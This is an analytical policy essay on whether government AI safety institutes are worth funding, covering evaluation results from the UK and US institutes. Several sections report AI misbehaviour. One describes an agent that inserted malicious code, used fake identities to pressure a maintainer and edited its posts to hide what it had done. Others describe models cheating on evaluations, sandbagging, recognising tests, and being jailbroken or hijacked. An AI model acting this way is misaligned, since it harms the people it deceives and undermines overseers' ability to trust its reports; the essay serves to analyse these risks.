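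When Britain launched its institute, the government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said that the institute put the Taskforce on a "permanent footing". Suppose the government in the example was unwilling to close the institute for 20 years, although the need could arise only in the first five. The cost would be £2 billion, and the break-even chance would rise to 10%. Ministers could reduce this problem by setting a date when the institute's funding ends unless they renew it, and by deciding beforehand what findings would justify renewal.

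A later government may also use the institute for purposes its founders dislike. In the US, for example, a later administration gave the center the task of guarding American companies against foreign regulation, which its founders had not done. Besley and Persson find that governments invest less in state capacity when they expect to lose power, because a rival could use that capacity against their interests.

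### Two claims of irreversibility

People who want to restrict AI and people who oppose early rules both say the other side's policy would be hard to undo. Each side can appeal to option value theory, which favors delaying whichever action is irreversible.

Advocates of restriction point out that no law can recall every copy of an open-weight model once a company has published it. Some also fear harms that would themselves be permanent, such as a loss of human control.

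Opponents of early rules point to the harm regulation can do. The UK institute itself warned in its May 2024 report that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". Repealing a law won't necessarily bring back companies that have moved abroad, or make up for the years patients went without a treatment that AI would have helped to discover. Companies that have spent heavily to comply with a rule may also lobby to keep it, because it burdens new competitors.

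The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, accepts in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. One of its examples is equipment that owners can't readily convert to another use, such as a fishing fleet.

The case for waiting depends on how likely people are to regret an action, as well as on whether they can undo it. In the valley example, waiting pays only if there is at least a 25% chance that the wild valley is worth £90 million. At a 10% chance, waiting yields £54 million on average and damming yields £60 million, so the government should build the dam even though it can never remove it. Someone who says that release or regulation is irreversible still has to say how likely it is to be a mistake and how bad the mistake would be.

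Some versions of each policy are also easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, at least until customers depend on it, but it can't withdraw open weights once they are released. Stopping one open-weight release may only delay the spread of an ability, though, if another developer publishes a similar model a few months later. A law with an expiry date is easier to undo than one without. Advocates on either side could make their proposals less risky by choosing the more reversible version.

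Funding an institute appeals to both sides partly because it neither blocks a release nor imposes a rule. But companies go on releasing models while a government studies AI and postpones regulation, whereas the valley in Fisher's model stays wild while the government waits. If release is the irreversible step, testing preserves the government's choice only when the most dangerous releases wait for the results. Option value therefore supports testing combined with some power to delay a release more strongly than it supports testing in place of rules, which was Sunak's policy.

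### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why societies struggle to control new technologies. Early on, a government can change a technology's course fairly cheaply but doesn't know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

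Advocates of the institutes in effect argue that if testers can discover the harms early, the government will know about them while control is still easy. This is plausible for deliberate misuse, because testers can find out before a model is released whether it helps people attack computer networks.

Other harms appear only when millions of people use a technology. A few weeks of laboratory testing cannot show how a model will affect employment or how much hospitals will come to rely on it. An institute can learn about these harms sooner by studying early users, but some people will already have begun to depend on the technology by then. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake.

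Early knowledge is also useless without a means of control. The UK institute lost some of its voluntary access to models in September 2026 when, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, but three years of work had not given Britain a secure right to see the models, let alone to delay their release.

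Suppose that a harm would normally become clear four years after a technology appears, but removing the technology becomes very expensive after three. Testing that reveals the harm after two years gives the government one year to act before removal becomes very expensive. If it then needs two years to pass a law, it will still be too late. It could act in time if it had already passed a law with powers that take effect only when a test finds a specified danger.

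## What the expertise is worth if the risk is small

Even if ministers were certain that no AI model could ever cause a catastrophe, they would still buy AI, regulate the companies that sell it and compete with the countries that build it. They would probably do all this badly without staff who understood the technology. This version of the information rationale depends least on the level of risk.

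Some advocates defended the US center as useful to industry in February 2025, when it reportedly faced layoffs. Fortune (2025) quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said the US center had a "basic, commonsense role" in coordinating work that the whole industry needed. A year later, Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill to authorize the US center to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes the bill's aim as cementing American leadership in AI. The bill's statement of purpose, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, mentions standards, research and innovation but not danger.

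If ordinary uses justify an institute, they should also determine its size, and the institute should do the work better than cheaper alternatives would.

### Taking a company's word

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows more than the other about something that matters to both. An AI company has run its model many times and knows which tests it left out of its report, while the official who regulates the company has only the report.

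A company might say its customer-service model leaks private data in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. An official who can't judge such claims could believe them all, which would reward exaggeration, or reject them all, which would remove the reason to make a safer product. The official could also hire a consultant, but would then have to judge whether to trust the consultant.

Now suppose the company based its claim on 1,000 test conversations without a leak. A statistician would notice that the true rate could still be 30 leaks in 10,000, and that the company needs about 30,000 conversations without a leak to support its figure. One statistician with access to the test records could spot this in a few minutes, so some of the most useful expertise costs little.

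Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers regularly send governments their test results and reports of accidents and near misses. They point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products. AI regulators have often lacked such information. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, for example, left out foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build many products.

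Technical competence is one of four things Kolt and colleagues want in a government body that receives these reports. They also want it to keep secrets, have the authority and resources to respond, and be independent. The US center has no regulatory authority, and its independence is in doubt. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reports that some critics worry closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings, while others argue they could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. If outsiders suspect political editing, they have to trust the government as well as the company.

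### Five ordinary uses

Checking companies' claims has the longest record. In 2019, NIST found demographic disparities in facial recognition, which mattered even though they posed no threat of catastrophe. But NIST ran those tests four years before the US center existed, so they support public testing in general rather than a separate institute. The center has since gained more access to general-purpose models. By May 2026 it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

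Advice on the government's own purchases is probably the strongest of the ordinary uses. According to NIST, the center has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. An agency that gets a bad result can decline to buy without a new law. If agencies spent $1 billion a year on AI (an invented figure) and better advice saved them 1%, the savings would cover the center's $10 million budget. The agreement shows that the government wants this advice, though not how much money the advice has saved.

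Standards for measurement are harder to value, because the benefits are spread among everyone who uses them. A company has little reason to pay for a standard that also helps its competitors, which is a traditional argument for a public measurement agency. The center's preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shows why standards matter. CAISI, as the center was then called, warned that its estimate of the model's hacking ability was unusually uncertain because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so a buyer who saw only the score could easily mistake a lucky result for real ability. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about 5 points.

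Assessments of foreign models are CAISI's most visible product. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. The British researchers estimated that recent open models, including V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind, but they measured only cyberattack skills, so both figures can be right. Officials deciding on export controls and companies choosing a supplier need someone who can tell them which figure applies to their decision.

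The Commerce Department has an interest in these comparisons, since it has also told the center to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules. A 2025 CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That finding was convenient for American companies, but that doesn't make it wrong. The center has a reason to be careful, because anyone can download open-weight models and repeat many of the tests.

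The same evaluations test for security flaws, including vulnerability to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or something else an AI agent reads to make the agent work for the attacker. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. GLM-5.2 also seemed more resistant to jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its own restrictions. A business that installs GLM-5.2 will want to keep any protection against hijacking. Resistance to jailbreaking is worth less in an open-weight model, because people who run their own copy can get around the safeguards.

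Most of these uses depend on publication. A small business can't choose a safer model based on a report that only officials may read, and a secret benchmark is not much use as a standard. In 2026 administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. A secret report on a weapons risk may still be useful to the few officials who handle that risk.

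### Who else could do the work

Universities already invent many of the testing methods, as they did with the Gender Shades audit, and are a good place to develop new ones. They are less suited to running the same test on every important release, because academics get little credit for repeating a measurement and companies may not trust a university with an unreleased model.

Contractors can supply people quickly, and a government that needs ten evaluations a year may not need a permanent laboratory, but it does need employees who can write the contract and recognize poor work. Existing regulators know their own fields better than an AI institute will. A medicines regulator, for example, understands what happens when a diagnostic tool misses a disease. But if 20 regulators each hire a machine-learning team, they will bid against one another for the same people, so a shared central team may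 cost less.

Private evaluators are the most serious competition to government ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest on tests run by AI companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, so that a company could not pick a lenient one. Fees from companies that opt in would pay for the system. The federation prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in its view, weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

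The proposal has the same weakness as voluntary government testing, because a company with something to hide may not opt in to either. Mandatory audits would solve this problem for both. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

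Private auditing would reduce the need for public expertise but not remove it, since somebody in government has to tell a good auditor from a bad one. A few dozen people could probably advise on purchases, set standards for auditors and check a sample of their work. If the risk is small, that seems better value than a large laboratory that tests every frontier model itself.

### Work that only a state can do

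Some tests need classified knowledge. To find out whether a model would help somebody build a nuclear or biological weapon, testers have to know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and governments have good reasons not to share that with a university or an auditing firm. A government can also combine test results with intelligence about which hostile groups are trying to use AI.

The weapons tests need a state, but they are worth much only if a model could plausibly give dangerous help. This is a serious problem for the claim that an institute is worth funding "whatever the risk", because other organizations can do most of the ordinary work that keeps its value when the risk is small.

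Some tasks would still justify hiring specialists with security clearances if the risk were small. An intelligence agency that wants to run an AI model on a secret network needs cleared testers, even if the worst the model could do is leak a file. Searching a foreign model for a hidden backdoor may also require secret information about the country that made it. However, these specialists could work for the intelligence agencies themselves.

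### What Congress could not decide

In June 2026 the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, Obernolte's bill to give the US center a basis in law. Members agreed that the center should exist and approved the bill unanimously, but they had to put a figure on its cost without knowing what that figure should be.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the basis of the approved bill, authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Congress must still provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the center needed, Roll Call reported. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*,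 Babin said that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

The bill lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal rules on recruitment and pay. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but again withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number was unclear. If each expert cost $400,000 a year including overheads, all 15 would cost $6 million, which is 30% of a $20 million budget but only 6% of a $100 million one. Most of the larger budget would therefore have to go on computers, contractors and staff on ordinary government pay. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff.

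According to its record, the House Science Committee approved amendments that added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research by themselves. The authorization stayed at $20 million despite the added work.

Agreeing on why to fund a center doesn't determine how much to spend on it. Suppose federal agencies spend $1 billion a year on AI. A center costing $10 million saves them 3%, or $30 million, through better purchasing, which more than covers its cost. A center costing $100 million finds more waste and saves them 5%, or $50 million. The extra $90 million yields only $20 million in extra savings, so the other $70 million needs a different justification.

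Standards and security work might provide it. If they don't, supporters of the larger center have to point to a harm worse than bad purchasing. To be worth $70 million a year, the extra spending would have to lower the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.07 percentage points, or about one in 1,400. In this example, a legislator can vote for the $10 million center without any view about disasters but needs one to vote for the $100 million center. Beliefs about risk therefore affect how large the institute should be, not whether to have one.

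The bill partly addresses the uncertainty. It allows, but does not require, the commerce secretary to study how much money and authority the center should have. The secretary must also report to Congress each year on the goals and metrics for judging the center's work. The bill expires after five years, so a later Congress would have to decide whether the work deserved to continue, though the bill does not state what results would justify renewal.

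Obernolte expected to know better what the correct amount was by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. Modern Action, which tracks legislation, still lists the committee's vote as the latest action. In September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that Congress was debating AI regulation but was unlikely to vote on it soon.

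## What the measurements have shown and how far they can be trusted

If the information rationale is right, governments that pay for institutes will learn things about frontier AI that they did not know. Three years of work now make it possible to test that prediction. A finding is weaker evidence for the rationale if a developer had already announced it, or if a university could have produced it with an ordinary customer's access.

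Only some of the results are public. Until December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the US center had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. The center has published only some of them.

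### Biology, safeguards and persuasion

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of tests on more than 30 models. The biology and chemistry tests used two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set. The best models overtook them in 2024, and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher, or roughly 61%.

Exam knowledge is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model's help, so a controlled comparison is more informative. In one, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with the internet alone. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their probability of success was less than 4.7 times as high, and how much less depends on the internet group's success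 rate. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply about 34% of the model group, and if half had succeeded, about 82%.

This is the comparison with existing tools that Martin Casado and other critics wanted, and it is evidence against the view that a chatbot offers nothing beyond a search engine. The companies already knew the question mattered because they had thresholds for dangerous abilities, which the institute also tests against. The public now has an answer from testers who don't sell the product.

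The institute also tries to break the safeguards that stop models from answering dangerous requests. Its staff found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system they tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The first attack used a weakness that was already public, but the second was new, and the developer presumably learned of it from the institute.

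Two models are too few to establish a trend. Other tests suggest that safeguards improve mainly where companies spend money on them, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. In October 2026 AISI reported that a different safeguard, removing dangerous data before training, worked on protein models that anyone can download and left their other abilities largely intact. However, further training by a user might undo the protection.

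The institute's work on political persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Its researchers measured people's attitudes before and after they discussed a political issue with a language model, and compared the change with a control group's. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than size, so a small downloadable model could rival a much larger one. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with verifiable facts, but it also made the models' claims less accurate. A university could probably have run these experiments, since they required no state secrets or unreleased models.

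A second study suggests a smaller danger. In randomized trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained accurate beliefs and lost false ones almost exactly as much as people who searched the web. AISI acknowledges that other researchers have found larger effects on belief in misinformation. Still, an official who knew only the persuasion results might have raised a false alarm by assuming that a model that can mislead people when told to will also do so in ordinary use.

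### Hacking in 2026

The institute tests models' hacking ability in two ways. In a narrow task, a model has to find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. In a cyber range, it has to chain many such steps across a simulated network. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

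AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish a range, so the ability was not limited to one company's models.

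In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by the time an expert would need, was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had shortened to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either rate implied.

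Organizations outside government could make these findings too. Anthropic had announced a leap in hacking skill before the institute published anything, and METR, a research nonprofit, had measured a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. But Anthropic had a stake in its own announcement, and some skeptics thought the announcement was exaggerated.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the public evidence supports about half of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and it was unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Records of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 142% above the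 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was funding the search with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found as many with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The institute's ranges were among the tests that put Mythos Preview so far ahead in Epoch AI's index, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Epoch AI's use of the ranges also suggests that the institute's work has some value outside government. Ministers got a second opinion on a company's claim about its own product, as Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023.

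### How far behind the downloadable models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, but this estimate rests on few comparisons. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and 10 runs on The Last Ones, a cyber range. The estimate comes from GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model four months older on the tasks and one almost seven months older on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, which was not the best model of its time.

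Other testers have made similar estimates. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lyptus Research, a private group, used 291 hacking tasks and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
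| AISI | GLM-5.2 | narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | almost 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | more than 7 |
| Lyptus Research | open models generally | hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall ability | about 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall ability | about 8 |

Defenders should probably plan for today's AI hacking skills to become available to everyone in about half a year, without relying on the exact month. A private group reached much the same estimate without a government's privileges, so a state that wanted only this number could have bought it.

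The next Chinese model's lag behind the leading models was harder to interpret because it varied by measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and four days before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its average of 17 steps was close to that of Opus 4.6, released five months before it. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, however, Kimi K3 had no obvious match among the leading models. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

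Most of the US center's other published work also concerns Chinese models. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which almost equaled OpenAI's GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, with 89.3% against 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%. An official who looked only at the knowledge score would have overestimated Kimi's danger to computer networks. Anyone could have run these tests, because the model and the Cybench tasks were public. In a less routine test, of political censorship, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

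### A test that reached the real world

In July 2026 the UK institute learned that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a test designed to compare two cyber ranges. The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

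In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent also left public messages with instructions that later agents found and used. The institute's staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. They found no resulting harm.

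In December 2025 AISI reported that models were getting better at skills they would need to evade human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power, success rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in mid-2025. There was no evidence at the time of models trying to copy themselves, or deliberately doing badly on tests, without a prompt. The July incident came later and involved neither of these, but it showed that an agent could turn to sustained deception of real people to finish an assigned task, even though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone.

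The developers already knew of similar events. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places the incident among a growing number of disclosures, and a second testing organization announced its own cases on the same day. The Decoder reported that earlier in July, OpenAI models had tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had found four incidents in tests where a partner had wrongly told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access. The institute added a detailed public account of the fake identities and of the failures in its own setup.

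That account also led to a new test. AISI reported that by late September it had built simulations of such attacks, and that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in them more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### From a score to a claim about harm

A success rate of 73% on expert hacking tasks measures how often a model completes them in the laboratory, not how likely harm is outside it. To forecast harm from that score, an official also has to know whether the ability carries over to real systems, who would be both willing and able to use it, and how well the targets can defend themselves.

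The ranges are easier to attack than real networks in several ways. Nobody defends them, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the attacker starts inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

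OpenAI and Irregular, an outside security company, reached different conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra can compromise hardened systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model succeeded at every simulated network attack but at only 52% of tasks in evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. Evasion matters because people monitor real networks. OpenAI, however, reported that Astra had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox and taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking.

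The two may have meant different things by "hardened". But a developer has had more time with its model than any outsider, so a model's failure to complete an attack in an outside test is weak evidence that it can't. Here the company reported the greater danger, whereas critics of self-testing usually expect companies to understate it.

Capability tests provide almost no information about motive. This matters little for hacking, because plenty of criminals already do it for money. Opportunity depends partly on price, and AISI found that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models got less far. The lack of information about motive matters much more for biological weapons. Very few people want to make them, and a novice with a feasible protocol still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.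 In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may simply have been keener. The odds ratio of 4.7 can't be converted into a number of attacks without intelligence about who might attempt one.

When the fear is that the model itself will cause harm, the question of motive becomes whether it would act against instructions. The 10 runs in July showed that a model can do so. They do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the institute had removed the filters and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

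Whether an attack causes harm depends on the target's defenses, which the hacking tests capture poorly. Hugging Face fought off the OpenAI models, and the software maintainer rejected the malicious code, but AISI judged that in several of the July cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being watchful. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with a model that succeeds against 70% of undefended networks and never against defended ones. If 2% of their targets are undefended, they will break into 14, and if 20% are, 140. Measuring the 70% more precisely would hardly narrow that range, while surveying the targets could narrow it a great deal. A government that wants to forecast harm from hacking may therefore learn more from studying its own hospitals and companies than from testing the model again. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges, which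 would partly address the problem.

### Scores that are too low

Testers can miss a danger because they fail to draw out everything a model can do. Results depend heavily on how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) they let it use. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on the institute's ranges and found that scores rose with more computing effort and did not level off. Two weeks of work on the software around one model also raised its success rate on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

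The UK institute caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but it makes the results a poor guide to the most a model can do. Without it, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the cap.

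A result can also go out of date when a newer version of a model has the same name. In April the institute reported that Mythos Preview could not complete its second range, an attack on industrial control systems. It warned that this did not show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because the model had become stuck on ordinary office computers along the way. By May a newer version of the model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

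Models may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI scanned more than 2,700 records of past tests and found none in which a model reasoned about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The scan could detect only what models wrote down. When researchers told a larger model to sandbag on a complex task, their detection methods became less accurate. Tests are also hard to hide from models. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed environment on its own systems, and despite countermeasures the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

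OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. So a clean result on a test of behavior deserves less trust than one on a test of skill, and even less if the model can recognize the test.

### Scores that are too high

Cheating can cause false alarms. If testers don't notice it, a model that found the answer online gets credit for a hacking skill it may not have. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked the testing software instead of the target. Every model AISI checked tried something of the kind. The Decoder reported rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

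The institute's staff read the records by hand before publishing and believe that no successful cheating has inflated their results. They can't rely on asking the models, which described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. But cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's awareness of being tested can also make a danger look greater than it is. The institute still can't say how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional exercise when it attacked the software project. If it thought the maintainer was part of a game, its behavior is weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it knew to be real, though a confused agent can do the same damage.

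### Too little time and too little access

A small sample can overstate or understate a model's success rate. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, compared with three of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could easily have been luck, although the newer version's success on the second range is further evidence of improvement. With 100 attempts and the same 30% success rate, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. Those attempts would cost $8,500 at $85 each, the price for Opus 4.6, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Somebody also has to read the records and check for cheating, and AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to do it.

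Short deadlines also limit which tests governments can run. The two governments published their assessment of Kimi K3 within a week, but they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

The developers decide how much access testers get. The UK institute often can't fine-tune a model (train it further), although someone who stole the model could. It also lacked full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. CAISI says its agreements allow evaluation before a model is publicly available, but an evaluation shortly before release may still be too late for some dangers, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Both the July incident and OpenAI's own account of Astra point to risks that arise during development.

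## Whether the findings changed decisions or postponed them

More accurate tests would not help a government that was going to do the same thing whatever the results. The case for the institutes therefore depends on what ministers, legislators and companies have done differently because of them.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a finding changed a decision or postponed it. A test that finds nothing may still have been worth buying, as the house survey was, so unchanged decisions don't prove the money was wasted. When a decision does follow a finding, the finding may not have caused it, because ministers often hear about a danger from several people at once.

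### Britain's missing law

In 2023 the UK government wrote that the institute's evidence would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance". The government did not say how much evidence it would need before writing a domestic law.

The Labour Party seemed to think Britain already had enough evidence to regulate frontier AI. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and after winning the election it made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by then.

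In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the chair of a Commons committee that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at the Labour conference that autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centers to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A company that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban.

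Ministers had paid for three years of evidence about what AI could do, but Narayan then defended the lack of a law by talking about copyright and electricity. Neither reason came from testing a model, so no result from the institute could have changed a decision based on them. These reasons also offer little protection, since people in Britain mostly use models that companies train abroad.

After AI agents went beyond their operators' intentions several times in the summer of 2026, the government announced a team to respond to such incidents. One incident happened in the UK institute's tests, but OpenAI had disclosed another, the attack on Hugging Face, so ministers would have known about the problem without the institute.

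*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then reviewed the arrangements as a whole. It praises the institute's testing but lists ten gaps around it. The first is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk it would accept. The government also has no legal power to obtain a model or halt its release, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

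### The letter of November 29

The best candidate for a finding that changed British policy is in a letter that the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times reported these passages in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

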